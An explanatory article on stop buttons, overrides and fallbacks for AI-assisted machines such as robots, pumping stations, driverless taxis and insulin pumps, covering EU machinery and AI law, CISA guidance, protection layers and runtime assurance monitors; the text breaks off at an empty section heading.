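# Human override and stop mechanisms in AI-assisted control systems

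## What it means to stop or override an AI-assisted machine

A human override or stop mechanism lets a person halt a machine, or take command of it, while software is running it. Industrial machines have had such controls for generations, the most familiar being a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The subject has become harder because AI, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote, now helps to drive vehicles, run industrial plant and dose patients. Some of these machines have nobody beside them, and some can cause harm by stopping.

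A factory robot is the simplest case. A worker next to a robot arm that is packing boxes sees the gripper catch a colleague's sleeve and hits the stop button. The button latches down and opens two electrical contacts. On arms made by the Danish company Universal Robots, these contacts feed a pair of inputs to a safety controller, separate from the standard controller that runs the packing program. The safety controller then commands every joint to stop, monitors the joints until all are still, and removes their power, according to the company's *Safety Functions Table*. Mechanical brakes hold the arm in place. For its arms of a few years ago, Universal Robots (2018) gave a realistic maximum stopping time of about 300 milliseconds for the smallest model and 400 for two larger ones. A gripper moving at one metre per second and slowing evenly would still travel about 20 centimetres in 400 milliseconds.

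The packing program, AI or not, plays no part in this sequence, and the worker does not need to understand what it was doing. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops (number 13850), requires that a single human action start the stop and that the stop override every other function in every operating mode. Designers must also ensure that a person deciding whether to use the stop does not need to weigh the consequences. That last condition is easy to meet for a robot arm, but much of the trouble with AI-assisted machines comes from those where it is not easy to meet.

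### The control loop and where AI enters it

A machine under automatic control repeats a short cycle. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a correction, and an actuator, such as a motor or a hydraulic cylinder, carries the correction out. Then the sensor measures again. In a plant the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors and valves by fixed logic, many times a second. For a pump that keeps a tank from overfilling, the logic can be as simple as

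u = K(y − r)

where y is the measured water level, r the target level, K a fixed number that sets how strongly the pump responds, and u the pump speed, with zero as its floor. When the water rises further above the target, the pump runs faster.

AI can enter this loop in three places. It can advise a person, and r then changes only if someone reads the recommendation and types in a new value. It can adjust r or K itself while the PLC still computes u. Or it can replace the formula and produce u directly, as when a neural network turns camera images into steering and braking commands.

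In infrastructure, cautious uses of AI predominate, at least in published guidance. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from the US and six other countries, lists mainly predictive models that flag failing equipment or recommend settings to staff. Some modern PLCs, it adds, also run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing. The agencies urge care with AI that acts directly on control, where "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and their voluntary advice to plant owners is to limit such control unless a human is in the loop. A driverless car could not follow this advice and remain driverless, because AI commands its actuators whenever it moves.

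The AI's place in the loop also determines what happens when somebody switches it off. If the AI is an adviser, the machine keeps running unchanged. If it is a tuner, the PLC keeps regulating to the last target the AI wrote, and if that target was the fault, the fault stays until somebody restores a known good value. If the AI commands the actuators directly, switching it off leaves them without commands, so something else has to take over, sometimes within a fraction of a second.

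### Stops, overrides and fallbacks

"Off switch" is a loose term for several different commands. A normal stop ends the work in an orderly way. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the control brings the machine safely to a complete standstill, and the energy supply to the actuators is then cut off. An emergency stop halts a hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new danger. It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset allows the machine to be restarted but does not restart it. Universal Robots' *Connecting an Emergency Stop Device vs. a Safeguard Protective Device* (2020) tells customers to fit a separate button for stops at shift changes and coffee breaks, because every emergency stop wears the brakes and excessive use can invalidate the warranty.

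The safety-equipment maker Pilz notes in *Emergency switching off circuit* that people often confuse cutting off the power with an emergency stop. Emergency switching off disconnects the supply to protect against electric shock. An emergency stop protects against dangerous movement and may leave parts of the machine live. After an emergency stop, for example, a Universal Robots arm has no power in its joints, but its control box does. It is a mistake to assume that an emergency stop cuts all power, but cutting all power to stop a machine can be worse. A magnetic chuck (a clamp that grips a workpiece by magnetism) may let go if it loses current, and ISO notes that such equipment may have to keep running through an emergency stop.

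An override is a human command that takes precedence over the AI's command, and the machine may keep running. A driver overrides a lane-keeping system by turning the wheel against it, and takes over if they then keep steering. Switching off only the AI is broader than an override because it removes the software from control while the rest of the machine keeps working. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to agree with vendors on when AI features can be disabled, and to give the operator control over disabling them.

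All of this depends on the fallback, the simpler control, human or automatic, that takes over when the AI is switched off or fails. The same guidance recommends mechanisms for returning a process to conventional automation or manual operation, and thresholds of poor performance at which the plant stops using the AI even if nobody has complained. Without a working fallback, switching off the AI in effect stops the machine, and perhaps stops it badly. The most important thing is that the machine reaches a safe state, where the risk of harm is acceptably low, which for the packing robot means standing still.

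### The three stop categories

Engineers sort stops by what happens to the motor's power. The categories come from the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2016), standard IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for robot users.

- **Category 0** removes power immediately. A Universal Robots arm does this when its safety system detects a fault, and Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* gives a cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit as an example.
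- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then removes power. The packing robot's red button works this way. Makers time the second step differently: Universal Robots waits for a monitored standstill, while the IRC5 robot controller, in the manual section *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, removes power after about one second.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. When a worker reaches through a light curtain, the arm pauses and holds its position. If the risk assessment allows, it carries on by itself once the worker withdraws.

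Only categories 0 and 1 count as an emergency stop. A motor that still has power can move again.

Category 0 isn't necessarily the quickest of the three stops, though it sounds like the safest. The worst case in the Universal Robots figures is 1,250 milliseconds, which assumes that the monitoring of every joint fails at once and that the arm loses power 524 milliseconds later, while moving at maximum speed. The arm takes the remaining 726 milliseconds to come to rest without its motors, about twice as long as the controlled stop. Power can help stop a robot arm, and it can also help stop much larger machines.

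### Local and remote control

Controls are best classed as local or remote by what must be working for a command to succeed, rather than by distance. A local control needs only the equipment at the machine or site. For the red button, that means the contacts, some cable, the safety controller and the brakes. A remote control also needs something outside, such as a mobile network, a supplier's server, a valid login or an attentive person at a desk. A control room on the far side of a refinery is therefore local if it uses the plant's own cables. A phone app is remote if its commands travel through the supplier's data centre, even when the person using it is touching the machine.

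A stop control that is on site may not be live. A stop button on a detachable control panel does nothing once somebody unplugs the panel, but it looks the same. To address this, the latest standard for latching stop buttons, IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), sets requirements for illuminated buttons whose colour distinguishes "active" from "inactive".

Designers can also make a machine stop when it loses its link to the operator. European Union rules require this of remote-controlled mobile machinery, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. This works well for a warehouse forklift but is questionable for a machine whose work must go on, because the machine can't keep running without the link. For mobile machines that run autonomously, the rules limit a remote supervisor to starting them, stopping them, or moving them to a safe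 position. Driverless-taxi companies use a looser arrangement called remote assistance, in which a remote person gives the vehicle advice or permission while the vehicle does the driving.

Several parties may want access to these controls. The operator is the person who runs or uses the machine where it is. The owner may be somewhere else. A fleet company runs many machines as a service. The taxi trade often calls this company the "operator", which confuses discussion of who can reach which controls. The supplier provides the machine, its AI or its online services, and may keep remote access after the sale. Bystanders have no part in running the machine but are close enough for it to hurt them, and they are sometimes the first to see that something is wrong.

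### A pumping station, a taxi and an insulin pump

Three imagined machines, each typical of its kind, show how far the answers can drift from those for the packing robot.

The first is a pumping station that lifts sewage from a low-lying district to a treatment works. An AI model forecasts inflow and electricity prices, and adjusts the water levels at which a PLC starts and stops the pumps. The station is unstaffed for most of the day. A technician employed by the water utility, which owns the station, looks after several such sites by van, and the bystanders are households whose drains run into it. If the pumps stop, sewage keeps filling the chamber beneath the station, and in heavy rain it may overflow into a river or back up into basements before the technician arrives. An emergency stop is still needed for accidents such as a glove catching in a rotating shaft. But if the AI sets bad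 levels, the right command is to switch off only the AI and restore fixed levels. The PLC is then the fallback. If it fails too, float switches wired to the pump starters can run the pumps, or a technician can work them by hand from the panel.

In a driverless taxi, the person present is a passenger, who may be unable to drive and may have no steering wheel within reach. Around the car are pedestrians, cyclists and sometimes a fire crew trying to get past, while the fleet company's staff are in an office miles away. AI controls the steering and brakes directly. Stopping can mean braking hard where the car is, which is right if a child has run out but wrong on a level crossing. It can also mean reaching a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip, preferably out of traffic. The first fallback has to be an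 automatic backup system with the narrower job of bringing the car to rest. Human help comes afterwards, through remote assistance or from an employee who travels to the car and drives it away. If a passenger's "pull over" button relies on the driving software, it gives a normal stop when that software is working but may do nothing if the software has failed.

The automated insulin pump has the smallest control loop of the three, and the loop includes the wearer's body. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm works out a dose, and the pump delivers it. The wearer, a person with type 1 diabetes, is both the operator and the person at risk, and is asleep for a third of the day. If the wearer is a child, a parent may operate the pump. Suspending delivery stops the pump at once, but insulin already under the skin goes on lowering glucose for hours, so after an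 overdose the wearer also needs sugar. A long suspension is dangerous too, because without insulin the blood turns acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis that can develop within hours and can kill. The fallback is therefore a fixed background dose that the wearer and a clinician chose in advance, or injections by pen if the pump itself has failed.

There are three views on what such machines need. The first is that a stop operated by a person at the machine is indispensable, whatever other protections the machine has. The second is that safety should rely on automatic safety functions, because many hazards develop faster than a person can react. A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as shutting a valve at a pressure limit. The third is that remote supervision can be enough, at least where the machine can reach a safe state unaided. A person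 can hold different views for different machines among the three, and the disagreement is about five questions: whether the stop works when the software has failed, whether a person can notice the fault and act in time, whether the remote link holds in the kind of emergency that requires it, whether stopping is safe, and who controls the switch when owner, user and supplier want different things.

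## The case for a stop control in the hands of the person at the machine

Defenders of the first view need only claim that somebody at the machine must be able to stop it, whatever other protections it has, and that this control should not depend on a server or supplier. They need not believe that a stop button makes a machine safe. Five arguments support the claim, and people often conflate them. The arguments from failing parts and from lost seconds require a local control. The arguments from perception, from responsibility and from unforeseen faults are less specific, because each could also support a control routed through a remote operator.

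### Senses, parts and seconds

An AI system receives only what its sensors measure, and its designers chose those sensors to detect particular hazards. A person next to the machine can smell hot insulation, hear a bearing start to grind, or notice that the gripper has caught a sleeve. Guidance from CISA and its partners recommends training plant staff to check an AI's output against vibration, temperature and voltage readings, and against their own senses. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on the AI may miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. The argument therefore depends on the person noticing what the sensors miss, and sometimes the person notices less. For example, the wearer of an insulin pump may sleep through a fall in glucose that the sensor detects.

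This argument requires a person at the machine with some way to act, but the stop control could be remote. A taxi passenger who smells smoke could tell the fleet company over an intercom, and an employee there could stop the car, if the intercom works and somebody answers.

The argument from failing parts starts from that proviso. A command succeeds only if every part in its path works. If the parts fail independently, and part *i* works with probability aᵢ, the whole path works with probability

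A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

and each extra part lowers A. The packing robot's red button needs its contacts, a cable, the safety controller and the brakes. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 attempts; the button then fails about 4 times in 10,000. A phone app needs the same safety controller and brakes, plus a mobile network, a supplier's server and a valid login. If each of those three fails once in 1,000 attempts, the app fails about 32 times in 10,000. These figures are invented, and both paths also need a person who is paying attention. But the button comes out ahead unless a network, a server and a login are together more reliable than a set of contacts and a cable.

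Having both a local and a remote stop is better than having only one. In this example, the button and the app fail together about twice in 10,000 attempts, nearly always because of the controller or brakes they share. The argument therefore supports adding a local stop, but not removing a remote one. It also assumes that somebody is there to press the button. When the pumping station is empty at three in the morning, it can only be stopped remotely, even if its local stop works.

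The longer a machine takes to start braking, the further it travels. If t seconds pass before the brakes act, a part moving at speed v travels vt in that time, and a further vs/2 if it then slows evenly over s seconds. For a gripper moving at one metre per second, every second of delay adds a metre to the roughly 20 centimetres it needs to stop. For a car at 50 kilometres an hour, every second adds nearly 14 metres. A remote supervisor has to see the problem on a screen, work out what it is and send a command over a network, and CISA's guidance warns that cloud-based supervision can itself add delay. A person within reach of the stop button avoids most of this delay, although human reaction time still limits how quickly anyone can respond.

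The case for a local stop control is strongest for fast machines with people beside them, such as the packing robot. It is much weaker for slow processes like the pumping station, where a sewage chamber takes an hour to fill and a technician has time to log in from home. The case is stronger there when someone is working on the pumps.

### Danger, responsibility and surprise

The next argument comes in two versions that people rarely separate. The first, about danger, is that whoever might lose a hand should be able to prevent it without having to persuade someone who is at no risk. Machinery law partly reflects this idea. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), distinguishes the operator from the "exposed person", meaning anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. If the operator can't check that the zone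 is empty and the machine can't block a start while someone is inside, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and exposed persons must have time to get out or prevent the start.

The other version is about responsibility. CISA's guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." A person who will answer for an accident but can't prevent it is only there to take the blame. This seems right, but it may favor giving the stop to someone other than the person at the machine. In a driverless taxi, the passenger is in danger, while much of the legal responsibility may rest with a fleet company whose staff are miles away. Together, the two versions support giving both parties a stop, but they don't settle what should happen when one wants to stop and the other wants to continue. Both versions concern who should hold a control, and the argument from failing parts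 is needed to decide what that control must be connected to.

The last argument is that a stop works against faults nobody foresaw. Automatic protection acts on hazards that somebody listed in advance, such as a pressure limit at which a valve shuts. CISA's guidance gives several reasons why that list is harder to complete for learned software. A model may become less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data, rare safety-related cases are difficult to capture in data, and adding AI to a plant "inevitably generates new failure states". A worker can press the stop without knowing what went wrong. It works equally well against a corrupted camera image, a bad software update and a fault nobody has seen before, as long as stopping the machine would end the harm.

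That qualification excludes many cases, including most of what can go wrong with an insulin pump. A generic stop can also be automatic. For example, a simple monitor can halt a robot whenever it leaves a permitted area, whatever the reason. A person can also recognise trouble without a preset threshold. That person need not be at the machine, but an unforeseen fault may be in the remote link. This is a reason to prefer a local control, though it doesn't show that one is strictly necessary.

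All five arguments rest more on reasoning about how machines work than on measurement. CISA and its partners list better safety and reliability among the benefits of keeping people in the loop, but they cite no study that measures either. Studies would be needed to establish how often people at machines catch what automation missed and how often they stop a machine that was working correctly.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

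For factory machines, European law largely adopts the first view. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive of 2006. Dealers may keep selling machines that makers lawfully placed on the market under the old directive before that date. The regulation's provisions on stopping are in Annex III, which sets out the health and safety requirements that designers must meet.

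Section 1.2.4.3 requires one or more emergency stop devices, which must be clearly visible and quickly accessible. The emergency stop must be "available and operational at all times, regardless of the operating mode", so a robot maker can't, for example, disable it while an AI program is learning a new task. Portable machinery that a person holds or guides by hand is exempt. So is machinery where an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. An AI-driven machine with a very fast ordinary stop might qualify for this second exemption. But the exemption depends on the particular risk, so a sewage pump would still need the device to protect a technician working at the shaft.

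Section 1.2.1 adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are meant to run with some autonomy. They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible "at all times" to correct them so that they remain inherently safe. The correction requirement is vaguer than the emergency-stop rule because it does not specify who makes the correction or from where, so a software patch from the supplier would arguably count. The Regulation also does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a machine that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose training ended at the factory.

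Under the same section, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once the command has been given, and both automatic and manual stopping of moving parts must be unimpeded. In practice, an AI controller must have no means of cancelling or postponing the stop. Where a machine has several control positions, section 1.2.2 requires that using one lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. A supplier's engineer operating a robot remotely therefore cannot lock out the emergency stop button beside it.

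Section 1.2.6 requires that no hazardous situation result if the power supply or communication network fails, fluctuates or comes back. The machine must not start unexpectedly, a stop already under way must continue, and protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.

Together, these sections come close to requiring a local emergency stop, although none of them uses the word "local". A stop that worked only through a supplier's server would be unavailable during an outage, which is hard to reconcile with "at all times". A maker could perhaps avoid the need for a local stop by designing the machine to halt whenever the connection drops, and separate provisions cover the remote supervision of mobile machines. For a fixed machine with workers around it, wiring in a button is the obvious way to comply.

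The Regulation requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Designers must first eliminate hazards, then protect against those that remain, and only then warn users about the rest. A stop may still be indispensable under these rules, but a manufacturer cannot use it to justify selling a dangerous machine.

The Regulation excludes road vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law, but not machinery mounted on them. These protections therefore apply to the packing robot's worker but not to the taxi's passenger.

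### The stop button in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the stop provision in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The provision covers "high-risk" AI, which includes AI with a safety role in certain regulated products and AI used in listed sensitive areas. The provider, the company that develops the system or markets it as its own, must deliver it in a form that people can effectively oversee. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

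This is much looser than the Machinery Regulation. A "similar procedure" need not be a device. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The ability to stop goes to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", who may be in another building or another country. The stop halts the AI system, which for a pumping station could mean that the pumps keep running on fixed levels. That may be the right outcome, but it is different from stopping a machine. The article does not require the stop to be local, so a button on a supervisor's screen could satisfy it if it worked reliably enough for the risk.

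Spain's AI supervisory agency read the provision much the same way. In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025) took it to require a mechanism for deactivating the system "and/or an associated procedure". One of the guide's two running examples is a smart insulin pump, and the oversight it describes is largely medical. Physicians get information to check whether the doses are having the right effect, and patients get a plain-language explanation of their doses. The wearer is the person in danger, but the wearer's role in the example is mostly to be informed. A European standard could make the requirement more definite, but it was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. DIN, the German standards body, published the text as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments open until 7 October.

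Article 14 also does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) because standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for AI in the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. After those dates, a provider that lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the article, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the provider and the user have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

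The Omnibus did more than delay the rules for machinery. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products covered by Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while for Section B the requirements are meant to be set through the product law itself. Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to a robot merely because its AI has a safety role. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's own start date did not change. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French occupational-risk body, describes the Regulation as now the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine.

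A worker beside a robot loses little by this, because the emergency-stop rules apply from January 2027 and require an accessible device where Article 14 would accept a procedure. The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A, so a high-risk AI that doses insulin will come under Article 14 in August 2028. Road vehicles were already in Section B. The pumping station is a doubtful case, because the list of sensitive areas includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not sewage. The Omnibus also provides that AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that saves electricity at the station might seem to fit that exemption, but its failure could flood basements.

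### Voluntary advice for infrastructure

CISA's guidance is voluntary, but it would give the station's owner more practical help. Its advice to limit active control unless a human is in the loop doesn't define "in the loop", but section 4.1 partly explains it. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can review them through their existing process for approving changes to the plant. If the AI actively updates the control logic, the owner should build in points where a person has to intervene. These could be triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state.

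For the pumping station, that might mean letting the AI move the pump-start level freely within a 20-centimetre band but requiring the technician's approval for any level outside it. The PLC would keep the old level until the technician approved the change. The technician wouldn't need to respond quickly, because waiting is safe unless the water is rising so fast that the old level is itself the problem.

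The guidance also asks owners to prepare to operate without the AI. They should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and keep a record of a known good state to which they can restore the plant. They also need a plan for the return to conventional or manual operation that section 2.4 recommends. Section 4.2 asks them to add the ways the AI can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety procedures and incident plans, since steps recorded only in the supplier's documentation are of little use to a technician in the field during a storm.

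The agencies favour keeping these controls local but don't require it. They tell owners to prioritise their own control over critical functions, whether the AI runs on site or in the cloud. They also tell owners to ask vendors whether a product can work without a continuous internet connection, and to settle this in the purchase contract. But they mean control by the organisation, so a utility could follow all of this advice and still keep the bypass in a central control room, out of reach of the person standing beside the pumps.

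### A stop for someone who cannot use it well

The hardest objection to the first view is that even if the person should have a stop control, they may not be able to use it competently. A taxi passenger may stop the car without seeing that it is halfway over a level crossing. A parent woken by an alarm may suspend a child's insulin when the real fault is in the sensor. A technician who switches off the AI then has to run the process without it, and may not have done so for years. In its guidance, CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI, and warns that staff may misread its output and take the wrong action. The better the AI performs, the less practice people get, so when a rare failure requires someone to step in, that person is likely to be badly out of practice. Giving them the right to stop the system might then do little except shift the blame.

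This is a strong objection to relying on overrides, where the person has to supply something better than the AI's command. It is a weaker objection to emergency stops, which designers must make usable by someone who has no time to weigh the consequences. Whether an unskilled person's stop is worth having depends on what a mistake costs. Let r be the number of dangerous faults per shift, h the share of them that the person stops in time, L the loss that each such stop averts, f the number of needless stops per shift and c the cost of one. The control is worth having if

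r × h × L > f × c

Suppose that a packing robot develops a dangerous fault once in 1,000 shifts, that the worker catches only one fault in five, and that somebody stops the robot needlessly once every ten shifts. There are then 500 needless stops for each fault caught, and the stop button is justified if catching that fault prevents more harm than those stops cause. At five minutes each, they add up to about 42 hours of lost packing, which is much less serious than a crushed hand. The button is therefore justified on a packing robot even if the worker uses it poorly. If one needless stop can strand a car on a railway line or flood a street, a worker who uses the button just as poorly may do more harm than good.

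The defenders' best reply is that c is partly a design choice. The Machinery Regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger necessary protective movements, so the stop can open a press to release a trapped hand. It also requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations, so the designer has to plan for someone pressing the button in a panic. At the pumping station, a switch marked "AI off" could restore fixed levels automatically, so the technician would not need to understand hydraulics. A taxi's "pull over" button could keep the car from stopping on the level crossing, but only while the driving software works.

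Training can raise h, within limits. AESIA's guide suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether users trust it too much. CISA and its partners note that keeping people involved in decisions also keeps them trained for an emergency. But a design that depends on somebody watching closely all day conflicts with the Machinery Regulation, whose section on ergonomics tells designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

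These replies work least well for the insulin pump. A sensor fault can make suspending delivery look right when it is wrong. Designers can guard against a long suspension with a timer that resumes the background dose, but resuming is wrong if the pump itself is delivering too much. The wearer has to know which fault they are dealing with, and improving the stop button does not help them find out.

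## The case for automatic protection that does not wait for a person

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems and what happens when they fail. Its practitioners generally hold that designers should remove a hazard or make the machine stop by itself, and keep the human stop as a last resort. They would say, for example, that a designer has left too much to a parent who has to work out in the middle of the night whether a glucose sensor or an insulin pump is at fault.

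IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has the same order of preference as the Machinery Regulation, with safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) repeats this order. For a tank that might overflow, an inherently safe design would use an inlet pump too weak to outpace the drain. A protective device would be a switch that shuts the inlet valve at a high level, and information would be a sign telling the technician to watch the gauge.

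A weak pump protects the tank all the time, whereas a sign or a stop button works only if someone is present, notices the problem, understands it correctly and acts quickly enough. The process industries have tried to estimate how often that happens.

### Layers of protection in a process plant

IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants such as refineries, arranges protections in layers, so that an accident happens only if several of them fail. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces the standard's diagram, which has the design of the process at its centre and the other layers around it.

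For a tank of solvent, the next layer is the ordinary control system, a PLC that holds the level near its target. If the level climbs too far, an alarm sounds and an operator responds. If it keeps climbing, a safety instrumented system shuts the inlet valve automatically. This system should have its own sensor, logic unit and valve, so that a fault in the ordinary controls can't disable it. The outer layers are mechanical devices such as relief valves, systems that limit the damage from a fire or gas release, and emergency plans for the plant and its neighbours.

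In this scheme the operator acts before the automatic shutdown does, largely to make it unnecessary. An operator who catches the rising level early can throttle the inflow and keep the plant running, while a shutdown halts production. The shutdown is there in case the operator fails. Plants often have a manual shutdown button too, but the safety calculation doesn't normally depend on somebody pressing it.

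Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how many layers of protection a hazard needs. They estimate how often something will go wrong, then credit each layer with reducing the risk by some factor. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, puts the failure rate for operator action at 1 in 10 demands typically and 1 in 100 at best. An analyst would therefore usually credit the operator with a tenfold reduction in risk, and with a hundredfold reduction only in exceptional circumstances. These figures limit what a company can plausibly claim, but they don't measure how often operators at a given plant fail. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) notes that some companies give operators no credit at all, partly because human error is difficult to measure on site. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* says many analysts struggle with crediting an operator's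 response to an alarm, because it is a manual action subject to human error in a way that a relief valve isn't.

Even the tenfold credit has conditions. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* requires any protection layer to be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem, so an operator whose typing error caused the high level doesn't count as protection against it. The layer must also be able to stop the accident in time, and the company must maintain it, show that it works as well as claimed, and audit it periodically. For a human layer, this means that operators must practice the response and the company must show that real operators can respond within the available time. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) lists stress, complexity and communication among the factors that affect this. HSE adds that supporting equipment,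 such as the alarm system, must be reliable enough for the credit claimed.

AI can undermine the independence condition without anybody noticing. Suppose one model sets a tank's target level and also filters the alarms so that staff see only the important ones. A corrupted sensor reading could then cause the model to overfill the tank and hide the alarm. The operator's response should get no credit as a safeguard, however skilled the operator is, because the same fault removes both the control and the warning. A separate level switch wired to its own alarm would restore the credit.

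### Runtime assurance

A safety instrumented system usually trips at a fixed limit, which suits tanks and boilers. It suits a moving vehicle less well, because whether a given position is dangerous depends on speed, direction and the road ahead. Runtime assurance is a more flexible method for such machines. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, combines an AI controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly, and a monitor that decides which of them is in command. In each control cycle:

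1. The AI controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle.
2. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that this action would lead to a moment later.
3. The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If it couldn't, the trusted controller takes over immediately and hands control back once the machine has recovered.

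The guarantee comes from step 3. Let S be the set of safe states, and let R be the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the machine inside S indefinitely. The AI stays in command only while the predicted next state is in R. If the machine starts in R, then in every cycle either the AI's action keeps it in R, or the monitor switches to the trusted controller while the machine is still in R. The machine therefore never leaves S. This argument depends on the sensors, the model, the monitor and the trusted controller, but not on how the AI works or why it failed.

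*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The AI can be very capable, but it has authority over the machine only while the safety conditions hold. The paper also distinguishes switching, where the trusted controller replaces the AI, from shielding, where the AI stays in command but a filter blocks or alters its unsafe actions.

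#### A worked example

For example, an AI might control the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows at 300 cm, filling the tank when electricity is cheap. With the valve open, the level rises at 2 cm per second. The trusted controller can only close the valve, which takes 10 seconds. In the worst case, water enters at the full rate until the valve has shut, so the level rises by another 2 × 10 = 20 cm after the command. The monitor must therefore act by 280 cm. At 285 cm the tank still has 15 cm to spare, but closing the valve may no longer prevent an overflow.

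In general, the monitor should close the valve as soon as

h + qT + m ≥ H

where h is the measured level, q the fastest rate of rise, T the time the valve takes to close, H the overflow level and m a margin for error. Suppose that the sensor can read 3 cm too low, and that the monitor checks once a second, during which the level can rise by 2 cm. The limit then falls to 275 cm. The valve may also close only partly. If it still lets through 1% of the flow, the level creeps up by 12 cm in the ten minutes that a technician might need to reach a hand valve, which brings the limit down to 263 cm. If the valve sticks half open, no margin is large enough, and the tank needs a second valve or an overflow pipe.

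The same formula shows why engineers are reluctant to replace the monitor with a person. T then has to include the time the person takes to notice the alarm, decide and act. If that is 30 seconds, the alarm must sound by 220 cm, even with no other margin. If it is five minutes, the level would rise 620 cm before the valve closed. That is more than twice the height of the tank, so no alarm setting would work.

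Margins also restrict the AI. With a limit of 263 cm, it can never use the top eighth of the tank. A monitor that intervenes too early sacrifices much of the performance that was the reason for using AI, and owners may be tempted to loosen its limit.

#### Tests on a robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested how much margin a real wheeled parcel-delivery robot needs to stay within 1 metre of its path along a pavement. They used simple path-following controllers in the trusted role and calculated in advance the positions and headings from which each could recover.

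They first ran 4,000 simulations using the same equations as the calculation, each reversing the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds. The monitor needed to look only 0.05 seconds ahead, or one control cycle, and the robot never strayed more than 98 cm. They then added wheel slip and sensor noise to a more realistic simulation, and with the same look-ahead the robot strayed by more than 3 metres. The physical robot strayed by more than 11 metres in the worst case. Looking half a second ahead prevented most violations, but only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept the robot within its limit in every configuration they tried.

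The calculation was correct for the modeled robot, but the real robot's wheels slipped. Engineers who adopt runtime assurance therefore still need physical tests with injected faults, because a proof about the model may not hold for the actual machine.

Jäger and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate a human driver and let it drive. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 42 cm of its path, with about one takeover per run, none much longer than a second. These results are encouraging, but the fault-injection tests are better evidence of how the monitor handles a network that fails badly, because this network mostly drove well and made only three runs. The monitor decided fast enough, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and about 4 at worst.

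Perception errors are harder to guard against than slipping wheels. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the software leaves a pedestrian out of its model of the scene, all later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the street. Simplex therefore protects better against an AI's bad decisions than against its perception errors, unless the monitor has its own sensors. A separate float switch for a tank is cheap, but a driverless taxi's monitor would need a second way of recognising pedestrians, and that would probably be AI as well.

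Runtime assurance can handle faults that nobody foresaw, but the monitor still needs a list of outcomes to avoid. For example, a monitor that only guards against leaving the pavement will not respond to a scarf caught in a wheel.

### What the safety standards say about AI

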